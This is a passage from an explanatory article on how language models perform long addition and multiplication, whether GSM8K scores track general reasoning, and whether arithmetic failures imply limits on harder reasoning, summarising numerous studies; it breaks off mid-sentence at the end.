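A 30-digit number doesn't fit into one token, so the model writes the answer a few digits at a time, from the left. The first digit can depend on the last column, since 4,446 + 5,553 is 9,999 but 4,447 + 5,553 is 10,000.

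In *AI-rithmetic* (February 2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google tested language models on adding two numbers of equal length. They generated 100 random sums for every length from 1 to 100 digits. They asked each model for "just the answer" and marked the replies leniently, accepting any that contained the correct answer.

Every model that worked without tools fell well below 100% accuracy as the numbers grew longer, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Bie and colleagues traced a large share of the errors to two causes.

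In a **misalignment**, the model adds the right digits in the wrong columns. The correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011. If the model shifts the first number one place to the left, the sum becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched such a shifted sum. A random answer would match about once in 50,000 times.

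A **close carry** is a column that only just produces a carry, or only just fails to. In 11 + 19, the units add up to 10, so there is a carry and the answer is 30. A model that misses the carry writes 2 as the first digit instead of 3. In 10 + 19, the units add up to 9, and a model that carries anyway writes 3 instead of 2.

| Model | Errors of these two kinds | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 |
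| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | Up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 |

Claude's errors were mostly close carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers.

GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so it could be more accurate on a 60-digit sum than on a 59-digit one. Its tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, as GPT-4's does, so any other length leaves a shorter group at the end. Claude and GPT-4o, which also seem to use groups of three, most often misaligned numbers by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which receive one digit at a time, most often misaligned them by one. However, the models that received single digits misaligned numbers more often overall.

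Errors on close carries were roughly independent of each other. About a fifth of all columns are close carries, so if a model gets 2% of them wrong, these errors alone will make about 8% of its 20-digit sums and a third of its 100-digit sums wrong. Predictions that assumed independence matched the errors of Gemma 3 well and those of the other models less exactly, partly because several models were more reliable near the end of the answer.

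Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with permission to run code. It usually wrote a short Python program and was far more accurate. The remaining errors came from sums where it either didn't use the program or miscopied the result.

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores describe the state of the art in 2025. Later tests have looked at small open models, which are easier to examine but reveal little about how the leading models now perform. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, October 2026) notes that commercial models have become better at arithmetic and often pass larger calculations to a tool.

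Transformers can avoid these mistakes. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer to add, then verified the method it had learned, including on the rare cases that usually cause trouble. They found no sums on which it would fail. Models trained on general text evidently don't learn such a reliable method.

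### Noise near a carry

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why close carries are so difficult. The paper studies how Qwen3-4B, a small open model that treats each digit as a separate token, adds three 10-digit numbers.

In the school method, a carry is a whole number. Wen and colleagues propose that the model instead estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

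Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1,000 + …

Here *r*₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, *r*₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units to 11. For the hundreds column, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, so the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

Suppose the model's estimate of Φ contains a small random error. If Φ is 1.51, the error hardly matters, because the estimate will still round down to 1. If Φ is 0.99, the correct carry is 0, but a tiny error can push the estimate past 1. The error rates fitted best with a standard deviation of 0.05, which gives these chances of a wrong carry:

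| True Φ | Correct carry | Chance of a wrong carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1.51 | 1 | Almost none |
| 0.90 | 0 | 2% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 16% |
| 0.99 | 0 | 42% |

Qwen3-4B's errors did cluster around whole numbers, and the curve accounted for 80% of the variation in its error rates. The theory also fits the Google results. When a column adds up to 9, Φ for the next column lies between 0.9 and 1, and when it adds up to 10, Φ lies between 1 and 1.1. Close carries are therefore the cases where Φ is within 0.1 of the boundary.

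When Wen and colleagues pushed the activations in the direction of a higher carry, the model wrote the next digit up, and borderline cases needed a smaller push. They also used probes to read the column sum and the carry potential from the activations, and corrected digits that disagreed with the probes' readings. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%, so the activations sometimes held the right information when the model wrote the wrong digit. Using the true carries instead of the probe's estimate raised the share to 96.0%, while using the true column sums raised it only to 90.5%. The model could add the digits in a column fairly well, and most of its errors came from the carries.

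### Multiplication goes wrong differently

Bolton and colleagues tested whether multiplication produces the same errors as addition, since long multiplication ends with an addition. They gave five small models 16,991 products, from 1 × 1 digit to 3 × 4 digits. For products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, the curve from Wen and colleagues fitted worse than a flat line at the average error rate.

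One likely reason is that the carries are much larger. When three numbers are added, Φ stays below 3, but in 99 × 99 it reaches 17. The model also has to compute several partial products before adding them, and errors in those can hide any pattern around the carries. Carrying still made the problems harder. Products with no carries, such as 40 × 22, came out right more often than those with several, such as 99 × 55.

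When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a product wrong, the digit it wrote was still odd or even like the correct one 92.7% of the time. Guessing would give 44%, because only four of the nine possible wrong digits match in this way. For 99 × 55 = 5,445, the model would be more likely to write 5,425 than 5,435. In the highest columns, however, most wrong digits were off by one, as in addition.

A model would make such errors if it tracked a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself, and it might use the circle with a period of 2 to track parity. But Bolton and colleagues examined only answers, not activations. The effect was also much weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma, so it doesn't hold for models in general.

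### Between reasoning and memory

Mirzadeh and colleagues contrasted genuine reasoning with the imitation of steps from training data. Addition inside a model doesn't fit either description well. Claude 3.5 Haiku has memorised that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5, but it combines this fact with an estimate of the sum's size, and also uses it to work out the date of a journal. Nikankin and colleagues likewise concluded that the models they studied rely on "neither robust algorithms nor memorization".

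Finding a memorised part therefore doesn't show that the whole answer came from memory, since people who do long multiplication also rely on memorised times tables. A model can also solve many new sums without having a method that is reliable at every length, as the models in the Google test did.

How far a model's method extends beyond its training examples depends on the task and on how the model has to answer. GPT-J and Claude use estimates and partial rules when they answer immediately. A model can use a different method when it writes out the columns or runs a program. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, ran programs for sums that it often got wrong without code.

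## Does getting better at school maths carry over to other reasoning?

People who quote a GSM8K score usually want to know how well a model reasons about other things. The score could be informative because models that do well on GSM8K also do well on other tests, or because training in mathematics itself makes a model better at science, programming or planning. Evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the other. Similarly, taller children read better than shorter ones because they tend to be older, but growing taller doesn't improve a child's reading.

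### Finding a common factor

To see whether tests agree, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. They usually put the columns on a common scale by subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation. With principal component analysis, they then find the weighted sum of scores

*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*z*ₖ

that varies most from model to model. Here *z*₁ is a model's rescaled score on the first test, *w*₁ is the weight of that test, and the squares of the weights must add up to 1. This sum is the first component. Its share of the total variation measures how well one number can summarise the whole table. If all *K* tests have the same correlation *r* with one another, the share is

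(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) ÷ *K*.

The first principal component accounts for 20% of the variation in standardised scores on five unrelated tests, and 92% if every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.9. Factor analysis, a related method, sets aside variation specific to a single test. It gives each test a loading, which measures how closely the test follows the common factor.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on eight tests, including GSM8K and tests of general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and programming. The first principal component of the scores was roughly an average of all eight tests and captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%. The second gave most weight to mathematics and programming, so GSM8K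 scores partly reflected whatever all the tests measured and partly something shared with programming.

The components also helped to predict results on quite different tasks. Using weaker models, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. Programming scores mattered for the predictions on both sets of agent tasks they tried, while GSM8K scores mattered on only one.

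Two studies from 2023 found different numbers of factors behind language models' test scores, but mathematics had a high loading in both. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, one general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in 12 tests, and a combined mathematics score had the highest loading on it, 0.96. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* identified three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. GSM8K had a loading of 0.87 or 0.96 on the reasoning factor, depending on the statistical method, and almost none on the other two.

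Models that do well on one test still tend to do well on others, even though GSM8K is no longer useful for the best models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and ten widely used tests, and reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variation. Epoch AI compared how 15 tests rank models, and found a median correlation of 0.79 between tests of the same kind, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 between tests of different kinds.

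### What remains specific to mathematics

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* analyses the scores of 19 models on five tests: GSM8K, MATH, MMLU, HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The first component captures 90% of the variation. After it is removed, GSM8K correlates positively with HumanEval (0.53) and negatively with GPQA (−0.80), while MATH correlates positively with GPQA (0.59). The author concludes that GSM8K belongs with the careful execution of routine steps, and MATH with harder reasoning.

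Negative correlations are partly built into this method. When five tests have nearly equal weights, each model's leftovers add up to about zero, which makes the average correlation between them about −0.25, close to the paper's average of −0.24. The −0.80 correlation is much stronger, but differences in test difficulty may explain some of it. GSM8K scores rose early and then levelled off, while GPQA scores stayed low at first and rose later, and a single straight-line component can't fit both curves.

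Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the same kind of leftover variation in newer tests, from 2023 or later. The first component captures about half of the variation and gives AIME-style problems nearly as much weight as GPQA. The second, which is only borderline significant, is high for models that are good at operating computers but weak at vision and the hardest research-level mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models are at one end of this component, which explains the title, and GPT-5 is at the other.

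### Why models of different sizes make tests agree

Suppose larger models do better on GSM8K because they calculate more reliably, and better on a history exam because they remember more facts. Neither ability helps the other. Write a model's score on each test as *s* + *e*, where *s* is the effect of size and *e* is everything else, unrelated between the tests. If *s* and *e* each vary equally on both tests, the correlation between the two scores is

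variance of *s* ÷ (variance of *s* + variance of *e*).

If differences in model size give the scores a standard deviation of 20 points and everything else adds a standard deviation of 5, the correlation between the tests is 400 ÷ 425, or 0.94. Among models of similar size, where size also contributes a standard deviation of only 5 points, the correlation is 0.5, even though the tests are the same.

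Real models differ enormously in this way. Within each model family Ruan and colleagues studied, the logarithm of training computation explained more than 90% of the variation in the first component. Epoch AI gives the example of a test whose results cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test would rank those two models in the same order.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found an average correlation of 0.64 between 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset of BIG-bench. It fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that model size predicted. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removing the effect of release date similarly reduces the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. GSM8K and HumanEval still have a correlation of 0.90 after this adjustment,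 but GSM8K and GPQA have a correlation of only 0.47, the lowest of any pair. GSM8K scores therefore explain about a fifth of the differences in graduate-level science scores once release date is taken into account (0.47² = 0.22).

These corrections may remove too much. If larger models reason better, and this raises both scores, subtracting the effect of size also subtracts some of the ability the tests are supposed to measure.

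Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the remaining correlation. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it helps with all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark tables would look much the same in both worlds, so telling them apart requires training a model on one subject and testing it on others.

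### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They fine-tuned one copy on step-by-step solutions written by a larger model and trained the other with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The table shows the percentage scores before and after training.

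| Tests | Before training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning (average of four tests) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

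Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both nearly doubled the model's mathematics score and helped with science and planning. But fine-tuning made the model worse at programming and much worse at simple tasks such as following instructions, while reinforcement learning raised every score in the table. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference when they compared more than 20 existing models, although those models also differed in many other ways.

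Changes in the models' wording suggest a reason for the losses. When asked to write a resignation email, the fine-tuned model chose 158 tokens that the original model had ranked lower, including many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively". The model trained with reinforcement learning chose only 14 such tokens. Fine-tuning had apparently taught the model to deliberate over every request as if it were a maths problem.

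The size of the benefit is harder to judge. Huan and colleagues summarise it with a transferability index, which divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics:

index = 100 × (relative gain elsewhere ÷ relative gain in mathematics).

The reinforcement-learning model has an index of 79.6 on the other reasoning tests, mostly because its score on the planning test rose to six times its starting value. Without that test, the index would be about 15.

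### Is it the method or the data?

Several later studies also found an advantage for reinforcement learning. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) repeats the comparison with identical data for both methods and reaches the same conclusion. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning does less damage outside mathematics, but that the gains there are limited.

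Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) got fine-tuning to transfer in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They started from the same model as Huan and colleagues and trained it on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written solutions. After one pass through the data, mathematics had improved a lot and other abilities had improved little or declined, as in the earlier study. When they continued for eight passes, scores on several other tests fell at first, then recovered and ended well above where they started. GPQA rose from 44.1% to 63.3%, and LiveCodeBench from 37.5% to 55.1%. Stopping during the early dip would have led to the conclusion that fine-tuning doesn't transfer.

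Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point to another imbalance in typical comparisons, which use eight attempts at each problem for reinforcement learning but only one correct solution for fine-tuning. When they gave both methods the same number of solutions, about 138,000, fine-tuning transferred as well as reinforcement learning, and with a suitable mixture of sources it did better. However, 90% of the solutions in the best mixture came from a model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The result therefore shows that fine-tuning can pass on what a model gained from reinforcement learning, but doesn't show that fine-tuning could have produced the same gains on its own.

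Some of the gains in these studies may have little to do with reasoning. Before training, Hou and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Reinforcement learning raised this to 45.7%, but some fine-tuned versions scored about 1%, far below what guessing would give. A model that does worse than guessing is probably failing to format its answers as the marking program expects. Learning the right format would look like a large improvement in general ability.

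### It depends on the model

The same mathematics training can improve one model's performance on other tasks and worsen another's. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model and Google's Gemma 3 12B on Huan and colleagues' mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions.

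Their explanation is that this training mostly changes which strategies a model prefers. The model becomes more likely to use strategies that solve maths problems on other tasks too, which helps when those strategies suit the task and hurts when it needs something else. In a sample of 240 questions, the Qwen model used an average of 3.24 strategies per question before training and 2.66 afterwards. But 12.7% of the responses after training used a strategy that none of the model's 16 earlier attempts at the same question had used.

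Small models seem to benefit least. In Ren and colleagues' study, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the data that had helped the 14-billion-parameter one produced long solutions but gained little or no accuracy. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics gained 5.1% on maths tasks and 1.7% on others, and that no model trained on a single subject improved significantly outside it. But size doesn't explain every negative result. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), training on mathematics improved results on maths tests from GSM8K to AIME but barely affected programming and science, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

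### What an arithmetic game can teach

Most of these experiments used competition mathematics, which is much harder than school arithmetic. Ren and colleagues also tried a simpler task, the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers with the four basic operations to reach a target. For example, one way to reach 36 from 3, 5, 7 and 10 is 3 × (7 + 10 − 5). The calculations are easy, but a player usually has to try several combinations and abandon the ones that fail.

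Fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter model on 20,000 Countdown solutions from a larger model, including the failed attempts, raised its GPQA score from 44.1% to 53.0% and its AIME 2024 score from 14.7% to 41.7%. Fine-tuning it instead on competition problems with short, tidy solutions produced scores of only 48.3% on GPQA and 17.0% on AIME. The sums can't have taught the model any science, but it apparently learned to check its work and go back when an approach failed, and it could apply this to knowledge it already had. Countdown training improved mathematics much less in InternLM2.5-20B, whose reasoning was weaker to begin with. It also slightly reduced the 14-billion-parameter model's ability to follow instructions.

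Training on puzzles can also improve a model's mathematics. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters trained only on logic puzzles after pretraining. The share of hard olympiad problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%.

Some problem-solving habits carry over between subjects, but a model needs enough knowledge to use them, and a gain in mathematics doesn't guarantee a gain elsewhere. These results therefore don't fit either of Epoch AI's two worlds perfectly.

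### TinyGSM: a high score from narrow training

Liu and colleagues showed in 2023 how far GSM8K scores can rise without broad training. They started with Microsoft's Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that scored 44.6%, and fine-tuned it on TinyGSM, a set of problems that GPT-3.5 had written for about $3,600 as variations on GSM8K's training problems. The fine-tuned model reached 81.5% with a verifier. At the time, few models scored above 80%, and most of those had at least 34 billion parameters.

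Memorised test questions probably explain little of this. After removing numbers and punctuation, Liu and colleagues found that only 22 of 11 million different synthetic questions shared a run of 13 words with a test question. This check would miss reworded copies. But without further training, the model also scored 75.6% on SVAMP, a set of word problems designed to confuse models with small changes, so it had learned to solve new problems of a familiar kind.

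However, the model wrote each solution as a short Python program and the computer did the sums, so the model had not learned to calculate. The 81.5% measures the combined result of how well the model turns a word problem into a program and how well a second model picks a good program out of 48. The only other test in Liu and colleagues' main results, SVAMP, also consists of school word problems, so their experiment can't show whether the training made the model better or worse at science, planning or anything else.

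An even smaller version, with 125 million parameters, scored 63.1% without a verifier. Llama 2 70B, which is 560 times larger, scored 56.8% while doing its own arithmetic. It is hard to believe that the smaller model is better at reasoning in general, so whether a GSM8K score reflects general reasoning probably depends on how the model was trained. Ordinary models with high scores had usually received broad training that improved many other abilities too. TinyGSM raised the score without that training, so the usual correlation is not evidence that the resulting model has those other abilities. Epoch AI warns of the opposite problem with its own index of general ability, on which a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field.

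### When a high score was informative

The agreement between tests also changed over time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* repeats its analysis for models from different periods, using GSM8K, MATH, MMLU and HumanEval:

| Release dates | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
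| After September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last row is weak evidence. With only four models, the first component must capture at least a third of the variation even if the tests are unrelated, and one unusual model can change the result greatly. But a decline is to be expected, because GSM8K had stopped separating the best models just as they began to improve quickly on harder tests. Hou and colleagues' experiment shows the same problem in a single model. Reinforcement learning tripled its AIME score, from 4.7% to 14.2%, and raised its average on 12 tests outside mathematics by ten points, while its GSM8K score rose only from 88.6% to 90.8%.

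A high GSM8K score was most informative for general-purpose models released between early 2023 and early 2024. It separated strong models from weak ones, and the strong ones usually did better on other tests as well. It was much less useful for predicting which of two models from the same period would do better at graduate-level science. From late 2024 it was little help in ranking the leading models, and for a model trained on millions of imitation GSM8K problems it was a poor guide to general ability at any date. Researchers first adopted the test before 2023, but only three models in the analysis from those years have results on all four tests, too few to show how well GSM8K tracked the others.

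## Does failing at sums show a limit on harder reasoning?

Anyone who has learned long multiplication can multiply numbers of any length, given enough paper. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 multiplied two-digit numbers almost perfectly but got every five-digit product wrong. Critics of language models take such failures as evidence of a limit that reaches far beyond arithmetic. Put as strongly as possible, their argument has four steps:

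1. Multiplication is one procedure, and it works the same way for two digits as for two hundred.
2. A system that has learned the procedure can use it on numbers longer than any it has met before.
3. Language models get worse as the numbers get longer, even after training on millions of examples, so they must be matching new problems to similar ones from their training.
4. Harder reasoning also means applying general rules to unfamiliar cases, so a system that only matches patterns will fail there too.

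Arithmetic suits this argument well, because nobody can blame a wrong product on missing facts or a vague question.

### Marcus and the model trained on sums

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the argument in *Math is hard* (2023), replying to someone who had insisted that transformers can multiply and had cited *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator* (2023). That paper is by Yang, Ding and colleagues, who trained MathGLM, a model with 2 billion parameters, on 50 million arithmetic problems with numbers of up to five digits. They then added 50,000 problems with numbers of five to 12 digits. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

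| Digits | Multiplication only, GPT-4 | Multiplication only, MathGLM | Mixed operations, GPT-4 | Mixed operations, MathGLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.4 | 99.9 | | |
| 3 | 30.3 | 98.3 | | |
| 4 | 5.3 | 94.9 | | |
| 5 | 0.0 | 89.9 | 6.7 | 85.2 |
| 8 | | | 3.1 | 67.7 |
| 10 | | | 3.3 | 65.8 |
| 12 | | | 6.9 | 41.1 |

Marcus pointed out that a calculator would score 100% at every length. He took the decline to mean that MathGLM does well near its training examples but never reaches "a complete, abstract, reliable representation of what multiplication is". He concluded that nobody should trust language models on their own, though he thought a hybrid system might work.

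Marcus was right that the paper overstated its accuracy. Its abstract claims almost 100%, but the model scored 93.0% on the main test. Nearly all its wrong answers were within 1% of the right ones, but that doesn't help someone who needs the exact product. However, Marcus presented the fall from 85% to 41% as a multiplication result, even though those problems mix several operations, including division, and an error in any one makes the answer wrong.

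How MathGLM had to multiply matters more. Its training solutions carried out one operation per line, and Yang and colleagues found that this raised its score from 40.8% to 93.0%. But the solutions gave each product in a single step, as in 9,978 × 1,335 = 13,320,630, without the rows of partial products that a child writes down. The test therefore measured something closer to mental multiplication, and few people who understand multiplication could multiply two 12-digit numbers in their heads.

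Very simple networks can multiply four-digit numbers if they write out the partial products. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) shows three models' answers to 1,394 × 8,618. A network with a simpler design than a transformer multiplied each digit of one number by each digit of the other, wrote down the 16 results, and added them to get the correct answer, 12,013,492. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered immediately and were off by 200 and 560, respectively. This single example shows that the method can work, but not how often.

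### Matching familiar pieces

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) did teach a model the steps, and it still failed on larger problems. Their paper, *Faith and Fate*, covers multiplication, logic puzzles and a task of picking numbers from a list to get the largest total without picking adjacent ones. It represents each calculation as a graph of partial results. For 7 × 49, the graph contains 7 × 9 = 63, the 3 to write down, the 6 to carry, 7 × 4 = 28, and 28 + 6 = 34. Writing 34 before the 3 gives 343. Larger numbers make the graph wider and deeper.

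Without extra training, ChatGPT got 55% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and GPT-4 got 59%. Accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew to five digits. (Yang and colleagues measured 30% for GPT-4 on three-digit numbers, so the set-up clearly matters.)

Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but did very badly on larger ones. Training it on problems with every step written out gave the same pattern. They also kept training long after the scores had levelled off, in case a general method emerged late, but none did. This training cost $50,000 without the written steps and $40,000 with them.

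Three further findings suggested that the models were piecing together familiar fragments:

- **Frequency.** When the model got a problem right, the partial calculations it needed had appeared more often in its training data than when it got one wrong.
- **Depth.** The models were almost always right on the earliest partial results, but accuracy fell sharply for results that depended on many others. Most wrong values came from a correct operation on a wrong earlier value.
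- **Right answers from wrong steps.** On products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size absent from training, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one mistake in the written steps.

The last finding is hard to explain if the model was following the procedure it wrote down. The frequency result is weaker evidence, since common fragments may also be easier, and Dziri and colleagues couldn't examine the activations of the models they tested. The second finding doesn't point to pattern matching in particular, because a careful pupil who makes one early slip will also produce a string of correct operations on wrong numbers.

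These experiments are good evidence that GPT-3 did not learn a general method for multiplication, even from worked steps. They are weaker evidence about what transformers in general can learn, since Quirke and colleagues, as described earlier, trained a small transformer to add by a method they could verify.

### Do errors pile up?

*Faith and Fate* also contains two theorems about long calculations, one of which covers problems made of *n* separate parts, such as the rows of a long multiplication. If each part has an independent chance ε of going wrong, and wrong parts rarely combine into a right answer, the success rate can't be much above (1 − ε)ⁿ.

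The other theorem covers a chain in which each step starts from the result of the last. Let *s*ₙ be the chance that the result is right after *n* steps, ε the chance of a mistake at each step, and *c* the highest chance that a step turns a wrong result back into a right one. Then

*s*ₙ ≤ (1 − ε − *c*) × *s*ₙ₋₁ + *c*.

As the chain gets longer, this upper limit approaches *c* ÷ (*c* + ε). Dziri and colleagues assume that *c* is far smaller than ε, so the success rate falls almost to zero.

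Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a similar argument in 2023 about everything a language model writes. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, illustrate it with a model that gets each token wrong 1% of the time. Such a model would write 100 tokens without an error only 37% of the time. By the same formula, it would write 1,000 tokens without an error about once in 23,000 attempts.

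All of this applies to any solver that sometimes makes mistakes, including a person with a pencil. People still manage long calculations because they check their work, and the theorem on chains shows how much this matters. Dziri and colleagues chose a tiny *c* because they had lucky recoveries in mind, where a mistake happens to lead back to the right number. A solver that looks for its mistakes can have a much larger *c*. With a 2% chance of a mistake per step, the limits are:

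| Chance of recovering at each step (*c*) | Upper limit on success in a very long chain |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 20% | 91% |
| 50% | 96% |

The theorem therefore says little about a model that checks its work effectively.

### When mistakes are not independent

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, name two assumptions behind LeCun's calculation: each step has the same, independent chance of success, and the model never corrects itself. If both hold and each step succeeds with probability *p*, the longest task that a model completes at least half the time has about

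*H* = ln 0.5 ÷ ln *p*

steps. This gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Compounding can therefore work in a model's favour, because a gain too small to notice on a short test makes it able to finish tasks ten times as long.

The researchers tested the assumptions with very easy sums. Each model received a list of five-letter words with values between −99 and 99. At every turn the researchers named one word, and the model had to look up its value and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. When Qwen3-32B, an open model, answered without writing out its reasoning, it was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes.

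The models' accuracy also fell over successive turns. To find out why, the researchers altered the record of earlier turns. With a fully correct record, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, probably because the text had become long. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong totals. Earlier mistakes made later ones more likely, so errors compounded faster than LeCun's formula predicts. Larger models had the same problem.

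*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) describes something similar in multiplication. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so in 47,323 × 19,223 it must be 9 because 3 × 3 = 9. Mistakes in earlier digits shouldn't affect it, yet models often got it wrong when they wrote the whole answer, and did better when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits. One possible reason is that a model trained to continue text in keeping with what came before will follow wrong digits with more wrong digits.

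Models trained to reason at length didn't have this weakness in Sinha and colleagues' tests. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four additions in one reply without written reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100. The researchers conclude that models often fail long tasks because they don't carry out a plan correctly, and that failing such a task shouldn't count as evidence that a model can't reason. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also separates a model's ability to carry out a plan from its ability to learn a good one.

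Errors can also depart from independence in a way that makes a long text more likely to be right. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context, and that the rest become easier to predict as the text grows. If a text of 1,000 tokens contains only 20 that depend on distant context, each with a 1% chance of error, and the others are safe, the whole text will be right 82% of the time. They ran no new experiments, and nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula on a single task.

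A long sum has no safe stretches of this kind, because each extra digit is another chance to make a mistake. Bie and colleagues found that errors in carrying during long additions fit LeCun's formula fairly well. The compounding argument is therefore most accurate for long sums written in one go, so these sums are a poor guide to how models handle other long tasks.

### Checking, voting and tools

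*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) cites growing evidence that models have trouble correcting themselves without an outside signal. It separates noticing a mistake, locating it and fixing it, and proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder to fix. However, GPT-5.2 lost only 7 percentage points in Aravindan and Kejriwal's experiment with planted errors.

An outside check helps much more. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a 20-disk puzzle requiring more than a million moves. A single model would need an error rate below about one in 1.5 million to have even odds of finishing without a mistake. The system instead collected at least three responses for each move and took a vote. A few moves needed many more rounds, but every move in the final solution was correct.

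Voting on each step helps keep a mistake from carrying into the next step. If three independent attempts are each wrong 1% of the time, at least two are wrong only about 0.03% of the time. However, the puzzle has a simple known method, so the result shows that a system can carry out a very long plan but doesn't show whether it can invent one.

For arithmetic, a model can use a calculator or a short program, such as those that made Gemini 2.5 Pro far more accurate on long sums. The success of these hybrids doesn't refute Marcus, who had allowed for them, but it does weaken the inference from bad arithmetic to bad reasoning. A model that sets up the right calculation and passes it to a program has done the part that most resembles reasoning.

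### Olympiad medals and new theorems

Recent results count against the prediction that models that fail at sums would also fail at harder reasoning. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI performed at gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Bie and colleagues cite both results in their paper reporting that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fail at long addition. The Olympiad systems were different models, an experimental one and an advanced version of Gemini, but the same companies produced the successes and the failures within a year, using much the same methods.

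*AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that in June 2026, mathematicians gave four AI systems ten research problems from a wide range of mathematical fields. The best system solved six or seven. It used the same ChatGPT model as OpenAI's own version, which solved four or five, but it could consult a "council" of other models when it got stuck. The systems also produced a lot of nonsense, which expert graders had to sift through.

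Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, mention two larger results from the same year:

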